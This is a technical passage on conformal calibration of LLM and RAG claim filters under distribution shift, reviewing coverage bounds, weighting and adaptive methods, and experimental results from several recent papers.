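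This method's guarantee is only marginal, so coverage can be low for kinds of prompts on which the network predicts poorly. It is also unclear whether the method would help with rare subjects, because the embedding of a request for a biography shows that it concerns a person but may not show how well known that person is. If the operator can identify the groups that matter, a separate threshold for each is safer.

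### Unknown, small and uneven groups

The result on group mix does not hold for queries from a group the operator did not calibrate. If such queries make up a share u of live traffic, the guarantee for all traffic drops to (1−u)(1−α). With u = 0.15 and α = 0.10, that is 76.5%. A system can avoid this loss by abstaining on any query it cannot place in a known group.

Assigning queries to the wrong group is harder to notice. Suppose the boiler assistant misclassifies some discontinued models as current ones with similar names. In calibration, 5% of the queries in the "current" group are about discontinued models. Coverage is 92% for queries about current models and 52% for those about discontinued ones, which averages 90%. In winter the share of misclassified queries rises to 20%, and coverage in the group drops to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 84%. The guarantee applies to the groups as the system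 assigns them, so it can fail when the mix of queries within a group changes.

Finer groups reduce this kind of variation but leave fewer calibration cases in each. Five popularity bands and four topics make 20 separate groups, some of which may be almost empty. The conditional method can instead use a marker for each band and each topic, which gives a guarantee for each band and each topic but not for each combination.

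Questions in the same group can also differ in ways that no label captures. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (MACI) tests this by calibrating on easier medical questions and testing on harder ones. MACI used a separate threshold for each of three risk groups, defined by text features such as length, numbers and words like "always". At an 80% target, coverage was 68% in the low-risk group, 65% in the medium-risk group and 77% in the high-risk group. At a 90% target, it was 85%, 82% and 88%. The test questions within each group were harder than the calibration questions, so the condition for the result on group mix no longer held.

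Page views may not be the best way to define groups for a RAG system, since popular subjects can be harder to retrieve than obscure ones. Taghavi and colleagues trained small models to predict from a subject's embedding how reliably a retriever would find it. The correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers. They used the predictions to decide which subjects needed extra text in the index, but did not test the predictions for calibration. An operator could still compute such predictions before any query arrives and use them to group queries. The groups would then more closely reflect retrieval difficulty, which causes many failures.

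## Measured coverage under distribution shift

A separate threshold for each group keeps coverage on target when only the mix of groups changes. But almost any part of a RAG system can change after calibration. In experiments that reuse an old threshold after such a change, coverage ranges from nearly zero to well above the target.

### What can change after calibration

Let x be the scorer's input for one case, consisting of the query, the retrieved passages and the answer's claims. Let y be the labels marking each claim as supported or unsupported. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, so the mix of cases is different but a given claim in a given context is as likely to be supported as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. The table sorts some possible changes to the boiler assistant by type of shift.

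| What changes | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | A cold winter brings more questions about discontinued models | Covariate |
| Document collection | The manufacturer adds manuals for a new range | Covariate |
| Document collection | The manufacturer corrects a pressure value, but the index still holds the old page | Concept |
| Retriever | A new embedding model returns different passages | Covariate |
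| Generator | A new version writes longer answers | Covariate |
| Decoding settings | A higher temperature makes unusual claims more common | Covariate |
| Claim splitter | A new version puts two facts into one claim | Covariate |
| Judge | A new judge rejects claims that the old one accepted | Concept |
| Misleading documents | Someone plants a false page, and answers repeat it | Covariate, with cases unlike any in the calibration set |

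The type of shift depends on what x includes. If x is only the query, a new generator causes concept shift, because the chance of a correct answer to the same query changes. An operator who only checks whether live queries resemble the old ones will miss this.

A new scoring model fits neither definition, because it can change every score while the queries, answers and labels stay the same. Each kind of change matters for its effect on live coverage, P(S′ ≤ τ), where S′ is the highest score of any unsupported claim in a live answer. Since τ is fixed, coverage falls if S′ exceeds τ more often and rises if it does so less often.

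### A harder mix of questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect of a pure covariate shift. Their system answers multiple-choice science questions or abstains. For 95% of calibration sets, its threshold should keep errors to at most 10% of the answers given. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy.

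After the shift, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 9% to 11% of trials without the shift. Qwen's mean error rate rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%, which is still within the limit. But an operator has only one calibration set and can't rely on the average, and nearly half of Qwen's 500 calibration sets gave a threshold that was too lenient after the shift. Using separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced the share of failed trials to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 11% for Gemma.

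In this test, a question counted as hard if the model had low confidence in its answer. The threshold uses the same confidence, so that overlap alone could have caused the failures. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a different model's confidence to measure difficulty, and a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

### Evidence sets on FEVER

Coverage can also fall when the calibration and test cases come from the same benchmark. Jenkins and Cardei tested their calibrated sets of supporting and refuting passages on FEVER, using 1,500 claims for calibration and another 1,500 for testing. They describe this as a transfer test, but they calibrated the thresholds on FEVER itself.

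| Error level | Target | Support coverage | Refutation coverage | Support coverage with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 83.3% | 81.5% | 86.9% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 74.7% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

The largest shortfall was 12.7 percentage points, for refutation at α = 0.20. Part of the cause was that Jenkins and Cardei took the claims in dataset order, so the two samples probably covered different Wikipedia pages. When they shuffled the claims, average coverage at the 90% target was 88.6% for support and 83.6% for refutation. Shuffling removed most of the support shortfall but only a quarter of the refutation shortfall.

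Jenkins and Cardei attribute the problem to differences between pages. Those differences cannot be the whole explanation, because two random samples from one pool would be exchangeable however much the pages differ. The scoring model may explain the rest. Its training data included FEVER, and if that data included the calibration claims, the model would have scored them better than new claims. The threshold would then be too strict for the test claims.

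The last column shows the results of a repair by Jenkins and Cardei, who grouped claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page name and gave each letter with at least 30 calibration cases its own threshold. This closed much of the gap for support, but they did not try it for refutation, where the gap was larger. Some of the gain at the 95% target may also come from rounding, since a group of 30 cases has an expected coverage of 96.8% at that target. Because they chose the groups after seeing the failure, the improvement is weak evidence of how well such groups would work on new data.

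### From one dataset to another

Jenkins and Cardei also swapped thresholds between FEVER and VitaminC, with a 90% target. The FEVER threshold gave support coverage of only 77.9% on VitaminC, while the VitaminC threshold gave 93.5% on FEVER, because a passage needs a support probability of 59.5% to pass the FEVER threshold but only 8.2% to pass the VitaminC one. The VitaminC threshold gave higher coverage on FEVER than FEVER's own threshold did, but a threshold that low also admits more irrelevant passages.

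*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for a method that keeps only the opening steps of a model's reasoning. When the risk score and threshold were fitted to a set of arithmetic problems and applied to GSM8K, 14.8% of the kept portions contained an error, against a limit of 5%. When they were fitted to GSM8K and applied to the arithmetic problems, the error rate was close to the limit.

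Some thresholds do transfer. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds calibrated on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, kept error rates on the FActScore biographies broadly near their targets. This is an average over several models, so individual models may have been further off. An operator could not have predicted from the datasets' subject matter whether the thresholds would transfer. Jenkins and Cardei could explain their result only because they had labelled data from both datasets.

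### A new model version with the same queries

Updating a model can make coverage miss its target even if users ask the same questions. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on a series of tasks. After each step, they measured coverage on earlier tasks with the original thresholds and a 90% target. The tasks were mostly classification and multiple choice, so the output was a set of labels.

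By the end of the seven classification series, coverage had fallen by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by only 5.4. In the worst case, coverage for Llama 3 8B fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Recomputing the thresholds with the updated model on 200 labelled examples per task reduced the average coverage loss to 1.5 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the old thresholds rather than from a decline in ability.

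Coverage can fall while accuracy stays the same, as the vizier question shows. With a cut-off of 0.29, the set held Bosnian (0.48) and the correct answer, Serb (0.31). If an updated model gives 0.70 to Bosnian and 0.20 to Serb, its top answer is still wrong, so accuracy is unchanged, but the set now contains only Bosnian and no longer covers the correct answer.

Accuracy is therefore a poor warning signal. In one of the series, changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in coverage changes.

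With Pythia 1.4B, coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 87% to 34% after fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, while accuracy moved by two points. This is the most striking single result, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Accuracy started at only 30% on a task with three possible labels, so the model was guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The later fine-tuning steps are more informative, because coverage on the same questions with the same threshold went to 70%, 67%, 97%, 80% and finally 100%.

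Shihab and colleagues also separate the effect of the model from that of the data. Let F(m, d) be the coverage at the old threshold with model m and data d. Then

F(old, old) − F(new, new) = [F(old, old) − F(new, old)] + [F(new, old) − F(new, new)].

The first bracket is the coverage lost to the new model, and the second is the coverage lost to the new queries. For example, if coverage is 90% with the old model and old queries, 80% with the new model and old queries, and 76% with both new, the model accounts for 10 points of the loss and the queries for 4. Either term can be negative, so a change in the queries may hide a loss in coverage from a model update. An operator can measure the first term by running the new version on the old calibration queries. With a claim filter, someone must also label the new answers, since the new version may not make the claims that were labeled before.

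### Changes in precision and temperature

Coverage can change even when the trained model stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that operators often adjust to save memory or change a model's behaviour. These were quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and temperature, which they applied to the probabilities of single tokens (words or parts of words) before calculating how likely each answer on a fixed list was. They tested eight small models on four benchmarks, using 12 combinations of three quantization levels and four temperatures.

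The table shows average coverage across the eight models when deployed with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The target is 90%. The first column of results uses a threshold calibrated with the same settings, and the other two use thresholds from the other 11 configurations.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
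| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The averages hide differences between models. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.6% coverage with thresholds from other settings, which is above the target. But the worst thresholds for the same model and benchmark gave only 22.0% coverage when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four live temperatures. The worst figure at a temperature of 0.5 was 88.1%, so coverage at the other three must have been close to zero. The average set sizes imply that nearly every set at those three temperatures was empty.

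Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory of when coverage will fall or rise, but the way temperature works explains part of it. Lowering the temperature pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. For a question with two one-token options, such as A and B, halving it squares the odds between them. Suppose the probability cut-offs, calibrated at a temperature of 1, are 0.30 for a hard task and 0.80 for an easier one. On the hard task, a correct answer with a probability of 0.35 is in the prediction set at a temperature of 1 but drops out at 0.5, where its probability is only 0.22. On the easier task, a correct answer with a probability of 0.75 is excluded at a temperature of 1 but included at 0.5, where its probability is 0.90. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces coverage on the hard task and raises it on the easier one.

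These experiments did not involve retrieval or free text. In a RAG system, temperature also changes which claims the generator makes, so the effect could be larger or smaller. With a claim filter, measured coverage could also stay high even when the answers get worse, because empty answers count as successes. If a change of settings pushed every claim's score below the threshold, the filter would remove every claim and measured coverage would be 100%.

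### Calibrating on another model's answers

Labelled answers are expensive, so an operator may be tempted to calibrate on a published set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen and colleagues tested this on FActScore, MATH and Natural Questions. They calibrated thresholds on the 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 cases per dataset from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, then used them to filter answers by Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 360M. They compared these thresholds with ones calibrated on 50 queries answered by the model under test.

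With the GPT-4 cases, coverage often fell below the target, especially at higher targets. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on MATH. Chen and colleagues plot the results but do not give exact numbers. They conclude that calibration data must come from the live system's generator and scorer.

That advice is sound, but the experiment changed more than the generator. GPT-4 had no reference text, and people labelled its claims. The tested models did have a reference text, and GPT-5 nano labelled their claims. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss came from the change of generator, labeller or access to a reference text. Small samples also add noise. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration sets, even without shift.

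With Qwen3-4B, some entailment scores appeared robust to the shift because coverage stayed near the target, but the filter kept it there by removing many more true claims. Stable coverage is a sign of robustness only if the filter also keeps a reasonable share of the true claims. With Llama 3.2 3B, coverage under the same scores did not stay near the target.

### Plausible false claims

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when answers contain more false claims than the calibration set did. They left the calibration answers unaltered and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones written by GPT-5 nano. To make the false claims convincing, they asked a model whether it could have generated each one, and replaced the claim if it answered no.

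Coverage fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. On MATH, where changing one number can make a step false, coverage dropped quickly even when 10% of claims were false. Very high targets raised coverage again, but the filter then removed most of the true claims.

A calculation shows why a few false claims can lower coverage so much. Suppose an answer has 20 true claims, the filter normally succeeds 90% of the time, and each false claim inserted has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. Replacing 10% of the claims inserts two false ones, and coverage falls to 0.90 × 0.9², or 73%. Replacing 25% lowers it to 53%, and replacing half lowers it to 31%.

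The experiment inserted false claims directly into the answers and left the reference text correct. A misleading document in a live index could do more harm, because the scorer might compare the false claim with the passage it came from and give it a high score. But the generator might ignore the document, and then the answer would contain no extra false claims.

The choice of score has some effect on robustness to shift. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* also tested a mild violation of exchangeability by adding invented claims, and found that a model's stated confidence was more robust when the model could see the reference. In the later experiments, however, no score kept coverage at the target level as the share of false claims grew.

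Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration answers too. They kept the share of false claims in the test answers at 25% and used 10%, 25% or 50% for calibration. At 10%, coverage remained far below the target. At 25%, coverage returned to the target, but the non-empty rate was much lower than for a system with no false claims in either set. This drop was even larger on MATH.

The threshold has to be higher than the scores of most convincing false claims, so the filter also removes many true claims that score no higher. An operator would have to guess how common convincing false claims will be in live answers. If the guess is too low, coverage falls short of the target, and if it is too high, the filter removes every claim from some answers it could safely have kept.

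## Bounds and corrections when deployment differs

After a shift, an old threshold still has a guarantee, but the more the scores have changed, the lower the guaranteed coverage. An operator who knows something about the change can often improve on this by recalculating the threshold. Depending on the method, recalculating requires a limit on the size of the shift, a sample of unlabelled live queries, or a label for every live answer.

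In this section, S is the highest score of any unsupported claim in an answer, so the claim filter succeeds when S ≤ τ.

### What an old threshold still guarantees

Let D be the distribution of S for calibration answers and D′ its distribution for live answers. The total variation distance d(D, D′) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the live answer is independent of the calibration set, an unchanged threshold satisfies

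live coverage ≥ 1 − α − d(D, D′).

The proof takes two lines:

- For any cut-off t, D′(S ≤ t) ≥ D(S ≤ t) − d(D, D′), because "S ≤ t" is one of the events that the distance takes into account.
- Set t = τ and average over calibration sets. The first term on the right becomes the original coverage, which is at least 1−α.

In the boiler example, a cold winter raised the share of queries about discontinued models from 10% to 50%, which shifts the distribution of queries by 0.4. If the system still handles each kind of query the same way, the distribution of scores shifts by at most 0.4 too, so a 90% guarantee falls to 50%. Actual coverage fell only to 78%. The bound is lower because it covers the worst case, in which the threshold always works for current models and never for discontinued ones, giving 90% coverage before the shift and 50% after it.

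Operators rarely know the distance. S depends on which claims are unsupported, so measuring the distance requires labelled live answers, and an operator with enough of those could recalibrate instead. But operators can sometimes bound the distance from what they know about the change. If the manufacturer corrects a pressure value that appears in 3% of answers, and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.03 and coverage is at least 87%.

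### Giving some calibration cases more weight

A calibration set collected over a year may contain some cases that resemble today's queries and others that do not. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. The threshold is the smallest t for which

(total weight of the cases with Sᵢ ≤ t) / (1 + Σ wᵢ) ≥ 1−α.

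The 1 in the denominator is the weight of the new answer, which the formula treats as having an infinite score. If every wᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary threshold. The guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all n+1 scores changes when case i swaps places with the new case. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between case i and the new one. The factor of two makes the simpler bound above tighter when all the calibration cases come from one distribution. The weighted bound helps when the operator has reason to believe some cases are closer to the live queries than others.

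For gradual change, a natural choice is to multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), or 200ε, so a drift of 0.0001 per step lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points. If the distribution changed abruptly once, 300 cases ago, and has not changed since, coverage falls by at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points.

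Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting how much power moved between two states. With a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of the values. The weighted method covered 89.0%, and its intervals were about 7% wider. After they shuffled the data to remove the drift, both methods covered about 90%. This agrees with the theory, since fixed weights do not reduce coverage when the data are exchangeable.

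The operator usually cannot calculate the dᵢ, so the bound explains why sensible weights help but rarely gives a number to rely on. It is also no use when live queries are unlike every calibration case.

### Planning for a shift of limited size

If the operator can't say how the queries will change but is willing to limit how much, the threshold can allow for the worst case. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, let the operator fix a maximum shift ρ. One of their measures of shift is

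½ E[(r − 1)²],

where r is the density ratio between live and calibration scores, and the average is over the calibration distribution. If a threshold covers a share β of calibration answers, then under any shift of size ρ or less it covers at least

β − √(2ρβ(1−β))

of live answers. The operator finds the β for which this equals 1−α and uses the β quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold. The resulting guarantee is 1−α, apart from a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

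For the boiler assistant, a rise in the share of discontinued models from 10% to 14% is a shift of about 0.009. Allowing for it requires the 93.3rd percentile instead of the 90th. A rise to 50% is a shift of 0.89 and requires the 99.5th percentile. Estimating that percentile takes at least about 200 calibration cases, and using it would leave many answers empty.

These thresholds are stricter than a change in the mix alone would require, because they protect against every shift of the same size, including concept shift, which most of the methods below cannot handle. However, the guarantee does not hold if the real shift is larger than ρ, and Cauchois and colleagues describe their method for estimating a plausible ρ as heuristic.

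### Density-ratio weighting

The worst case is unnecessarily pessimistic if the operator knows which queries have become more common. Let w(x) be the density ratio, so that w(x) = 10 if input x is ten times as common in deployment as in calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use these ratios as weights. For a live input x, the threshold τ(x) is the smallest t for which

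(total w(Xᵢ) of the cases with Sᵢ ≤ t) / (Σ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)) ≥ 1−α.

If no finite t is high enough, the threshold is infinite and the filter removes every claim. The threshold is a weighted quantile like the one Barber and colleagues use, except that the weights depend on the inputs and the live query's weight is w(x) instead of 1.

To see why the weighted threshold works, suppose we have all n+1 cases but don't know which is live. Under covariate shift, the probability that case i is live is proportional to w(Xᵢ). The live score is therefore at or below the weighted quantile of all n+1 scores with probability at least 1−α. The operator doesn't know the live score, so the formula treats it as infinite, which can only make the threshold stricter.

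Coverage is then at least 1−α under the new mix if there is no concept shift, every kind of input that occurs in deployment has some chance of appearing in calibration, and the ratio is exact up to a constant factor, which cancels out.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a shift they created by resampling. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test cases, against a 90% target. Weighting with the true ratio raised this to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials.

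In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratio, usually with a classifier trained to distinguish live inputs from calibration inputs, which requires live queries but no labels. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 90% chance of being live, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The total variation bound also applies when the ratio is wrong. Weighting by a wrong ratio gives a threshold that is valid for the deployment mix that ratio implies, rather than the real one. If the operator estimated the ratio without using the calibration cases, coverage is at least 1−α minus the total variation distance between the two mixes. For an operator who plans for 50% rare queries and gets 60%, coverage can therefore fall up to 10 percentage points below 1−α. Barber and colleagues also note that input-dependent weights can lower coverage even when there was no shift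 to correct.

### How much data the weights leave

Weighting can make a large calibration set behave like a small one. Suppose the operator has 500 labelled queries, 25 of them about rare subjects, but half of the live queries are about rare subjects.

| Kind of query | Calibration queries | Share of calibration | Share of deployment | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 25 | 5% | 50% | 10 | 250 |
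| Common | 475 | 95% | 50% | 0.53 | 250 |

The 25 rare queries now carry half of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)² = 500² / 2,632 ≈ 95.

The threshold is about as variable as one from 95 unweighted queries.

A rare live query has a weight of 10 out of a total of 510, or about 2%. The calibration cases make up the other 98%, but α = 0.01 requires 99%, so no finite threshold is high enough and the filter withholds everything. A common live query has about 0.1% of the weight, so it can still get an answer.

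At α = 0.10, a rare live query gets a finite threshold, but only just over 8% of the weight may lie above it. If the highest-scoring unsupported claims all come from rare queries, only four of them can lie above the threshold, and the fifth-highest score sets it for all rare queries. A few labelling errors among those 25 answers could change that threshold considerably.

With two known groups, a separate threshold for each is better because the guarantee then holds within each group under any mix, while ratio weighting guarantees only an average over the new mix. Weighting is more useful when the shift depends on a continuous variable, such as page views or query length.

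### Kinds of query missing from calibration

If the boiler manufacturer starts selling heat pumps after calibration, the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues no longer applies. Heat-pump questions had no chance of appearing in the calibration set, so their density ratio is infinite, and reweighting the boiler questions cannot show how often the assistant makes things up about heat pumps.

A kind of query can also be missing from the calibration sample by chance. Suppose it makes up 1 in 1,000 of the queries the operator sampled from, but half of live traffic. A sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A live query of this kind has a true weight of 500, while the calibration queries weigh about 0.5 each, or 250 together. The live query then has two thirds of the total weight, so the exact formula errs toward caution and the filter withholds everything.

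An estimated likelihood ratio may not trigger abstention when a query falls outside the calibration data. Suppose all the calibration questions are about boilers and a user asks about heat pumps. The true ratio is infinite, but if a classifier gives the question a 95% chance of being live, its estimated weight is only 19. When the other weights add up to 500, the question gets less than 4% of the total, and at α = 0.10 the filter applies a finite threshold based entirely on boiler questions. The operator needs a separate check that sends unfamiliar queries to abstention.

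### Correcting the threshold after each answer

If someone checks every answer soon after the system gives it, the operator needs no model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level as results come in. At step t, the system uses the threshold for a working error level αₜ. Let errₜ be 1 if the filtered answer contains an unsupported claim and 0 otherwise. The update is

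αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the filter stricter, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore offset one error.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T queries,

αT₊₁ = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of errors).

If αₜ falls below zero, the threshold is infinite and the filter removes every claim. The next answer then can't contain an error, so αₜ rises again and never drops below −γ. Rearranging gives

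error rate over T queries ≤ α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

With an initial α₁ = 0.10, the error rate over 2,000 queries is at most 11.05%. This holds for any sequence of queries, under covariate shift, concept shift or both. For ordinary prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès prove that the error rate also can't stay far below α. A claim filter has no such lower limit, because an answer can be correct even when the filter keeps all of it.

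A larger γ makes the threshold adapt faster but also fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, the method with a fixed error level failed to cover the volatility of shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% coverage target.

Like a marginal guarantee, this long-run average can hide frequent failures on long-tail queries.

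The method also needs a label after every answer, which few RAG operators have. More recent variants, such as the algorithms in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), also need the correct outcome in each round. An operator could label a random tenth of answers and update only on those. The expected error rate would still approach the target, but the threshold would take about ten times as many queries to adapt.

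### CoFact

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts to a changing stream of queries without labels for live answers. It keeps re-estimating the density ratio and uses the latest estimate in the weighted quantile.

The ratio has the form

r(z) = exp(−θ · φ(z)),

where z is a prompt with its response and claims, φ(z) is a list of numbers describing it, and θ is a list of coefficients to be learned. Several estimators, which the paper calls experts, run side by side, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on queries. When its lifetime ends, each one starts afresh from the current combined estimate. Short-lived estimators react quickly to a sudden change, and long-lived ones are more precise when the mix is stable.

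For each new query, the method does the following:

1. Average the experts' coefficients, giving more weight to those with a better record.
2. Use the resulting ratio to weight the calibration cases and the new query.
3. Compute the threshold and filter the answer.
4. Update each expert so that it better distinguishes live cases from calibration cases.

The theory rests on four assumptions:

- There is covariate shift but no concept shift, and the density ratio never exceeds some fixed limit B.
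- The true ratio always has the exponential form above, with bounded features and coefficients.
- The function that defines the estimation loss is strongly convex and meets a condition on its third derivative. The logistic loss that Hu and colleagues use qualifies.
- After an initial period, the average estimated ratio over calibration cases stays above some positive constant, so the estimator never gives nearly all of them almost no weight.

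The limit B rules out kinds of query that are missing from the calibration data. The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy in practice, because a real change in users' interests may not follow an exponential curve in the chosen features.

Under these assumptions, the theorem says that with probability at least 1−2δ, the error rate over T queries differs from α by at most a quantity of the order of

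max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

ignoring logarithmic factors. V is the total change in the distribution of inputs, added up from each step to the next. The gap therefore shrinks as the stream and the calibration set grow, provided that the changes per query become small on average.

The published proof supports a weaker result than the theorem states. Its key step gives (V/T)^(1/3) instead of (V/T)^(2/3), and the final argument does not improve on it. If V/T is 0.001, the stated term is 0.01 and the proven one is 0.1. The gap still shrinks to zero in the long run, but more slowly. Neither version of the theorem gives the constants, so an operator cannot use it to calculate coverage for a particular system. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole stream, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail over shorter periods.

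### How CoFact performed

Hu and colleagues first simulated shifts on MedLFQA's medical questions and on WikiData, the collection of biographies that Cherian and colleagues generated. They used half of each dataset for calibration and drew 2,000 test queries from the other half. The MedLFQA shift favoured longer responses, while the WikiData shift favoured people whose Wikipedia pages get few views and so directly tested a move towards rare subjects. The shifts were gradual, followed a sine or square wave, or switched at random.

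The table gives averages over five runs for the gradual shift, with a 90% target. Results for the other patterns were similar.

| Method | MedLFQA, factuality | MedLFQA, claims kept | WikiData, factuality | WikiData, claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (one threshold) | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Conditional conformal prediction | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

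Only CoFact came close to the target on both datasets. On WikiData, however, the standard method fell less than two points short, so the shift towards obscure people left little to correct.

The conditional method's result on WikiData is surprising, because the method had accurate coverage in every band of page views in the original experiments on these biographies, and resampling people by page views should not change that. Hu and colleagues conclude that guarantees for groups are not enough under shift, but a difference in how they set up the method seems a more likely explanation.

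The share of claims kept is also unexpectedly high. A single threshold with a 90% target kept 78% of claims here, but only about 1% in the earlier tests of MACI, which used 2,000 of the same biographies. The paper defines an error as any unsupported claim in the filtered answer, but its baselines use code from Cherian and colleagues, whose own experiment allowed up to three unsupported claims. If the same allowance applied here, the WikiData figures reflect a much looser standard than the paper's definition.

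The simulated shifts also suit CoFact, because Hu and colleagues resampled the queries with weights exponential in a few features, the form CoFact's second assumption requires.

On MedLFQA, a method that estimates the density ratio once, from all the test queries, reached 84.9% under the gradual shift. When the test distribution differed from calibration but stayed fixed over time, that method still reached only 85.9%, while CoFact reached 90.4%. CoFact's advantage there can't come from tracking change. It may come from a better estimate of the ratio or from stricter filtering, since CoFact kept 71% of the claims and the other method kept 86%.

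With a smaller calibration set of about 240 MedLFQA cases, CoFact still achieved 92.0% factuality but kept only 61% of the claims.

The comparison with adaptive conformal inference is less useful because Hu and colleagues probably did not test the published version. With γ = 0.01 on MedLFQA, they report that the method kept 13% of claims and that 1.4% of answers contained errors. Under the published update rule, an error rate that low over 2,000 queries would have raised αₜ to 0.10 + 0.01 × 2,000 × 0.086 = 1.82. The filter keeps every claim once αₜ passes 1, so it would have kept far more than 13%.

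WildChat+, built to test a real shift, contains 1,450 questions that people had asked ChatGPT and that Wikipedia could help answer. The topics changed over time. The methods were calibrated on the earlier half of the questions and tested on the later half. Both the standard and the conditional method were below 90% for most of the test. CoFact was also too low for the first 50 queries, then improved, and stayed near the target after about 150.

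This experiment is the most relevant, but also the smallest. The reported factuality at each point is an average over about 100 neighbouring queries, so chance would typically move it by about 3 percentage points. The first 150 queries matter too, because an operator relies most on the correction just after a change, when the method has seen few of the new queries.

### One threshold for a new domain

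Raw text is too varied for a classifier to estimate density ratios reliably, and a large shift can give a live query so much weight that the threshold becomes infinite. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for an operator who has labelled queries from one domain and a batch of unlabelled queries from another.

The method trains the classifier on query embeddings of 384 numbers each. It then replaces the live query's weight w(x) with a fixed number λ, by default the largest weight of any calibration case, so all queries in the batch share one threshold. In the example with 25 rare queries, λ would be 10. Common live queries would then also get 2% of the weight, and at α = 0.01 the filter would withhold every answer. But for a heat-pump question, λ prevents an enormous estimated weight from causing the filter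 to withhold the whole answer.

This makes the output more useful but gives up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove a version of Barber and colleagues' bound for weights that depend on the queries. Coverage is at least 1−α minus a weighted average of distances between score distributions. The operator can't measure these distances without labels, but the loss in coverage is small if queries with similar embeddings have similar score distributions.

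That condition is doubtful for rare subjects. As with the prompt-dependent thresholds described earlier, an embedding may not reflect how well known a subject is, so the threshold can be too lenient for obscure subjects.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a 90% coverage target. With every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% for some pairs, and with several models it missed the target on more than half of them. The new method raised median coverage for every model and left fewer pairs with low coverage, but its answer sets were somewhat larger. It changed little where ordinary conformal prediction was already adequate.

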